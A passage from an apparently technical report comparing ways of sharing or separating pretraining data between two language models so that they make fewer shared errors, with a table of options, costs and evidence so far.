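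Results from the small models trained by Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos and by Li and colleagues suggest that models with a shared core of training data could still differ somewhat, but less as the core grows. *Deep Ignorance* and *Alignment Pretraining* trained larger models separately on mostly shared text. Neither paper appears to report how often its models gave the same wrong answers, so they offer little evidence of how much independence remains when two corpora share nine-tenths of their text.

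### The options compared

The table runs from the most sharing to the least. The costs are for a company that needs to train a second model. Two companies that already train their own models would mainly have to pay for the filtering and accept any loss in their models' ability.

| What the two models share | Shared errors the design could remove | Cost of the second model | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
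| A frozen base, with separate experts | Some of those from text on the experts' subjects | For each expert, a twentieth as much text as the base | Ability tested at 37 billion parameters, but not shared errors |
| All of the main pretraining, but not the late documents or post-training | Some habits of conduct and standards for a good answer | A small fraction of a training run, plus new examples and graders | Conduct tested at up to 120 billion parameters, with mixed results |
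| All text except on one subject | Those from text on that subject, if each model has its own source of knowledge about it | A full training run, plus less than 1% for filtering | Removal tested at 6.9 billion parameters, but not replacement with different text |
| A core of code, mathematics and reference works | Those from the divided web pages, including some common beliefs if the pages differ in kind | A full training run and the loss of some web text | Only indirect evidence, from very small models |
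| No training text or post-training | Most of those that come from data | A full training run, new post-training and a serious shortage of code and scientific text | Vintage models come closest, but nobody has published a count of their shared errors |

A frozen base is a reasonable choice for a company worried about a few known subjects, and cheap enough to try first. For unknown mistakes, a shared core looks like a better compromise, because it separates a large amount of text without anyone having to predict where the mistakes are. It would work only if the pages were divided by period, language or kind of writer rather than at random.
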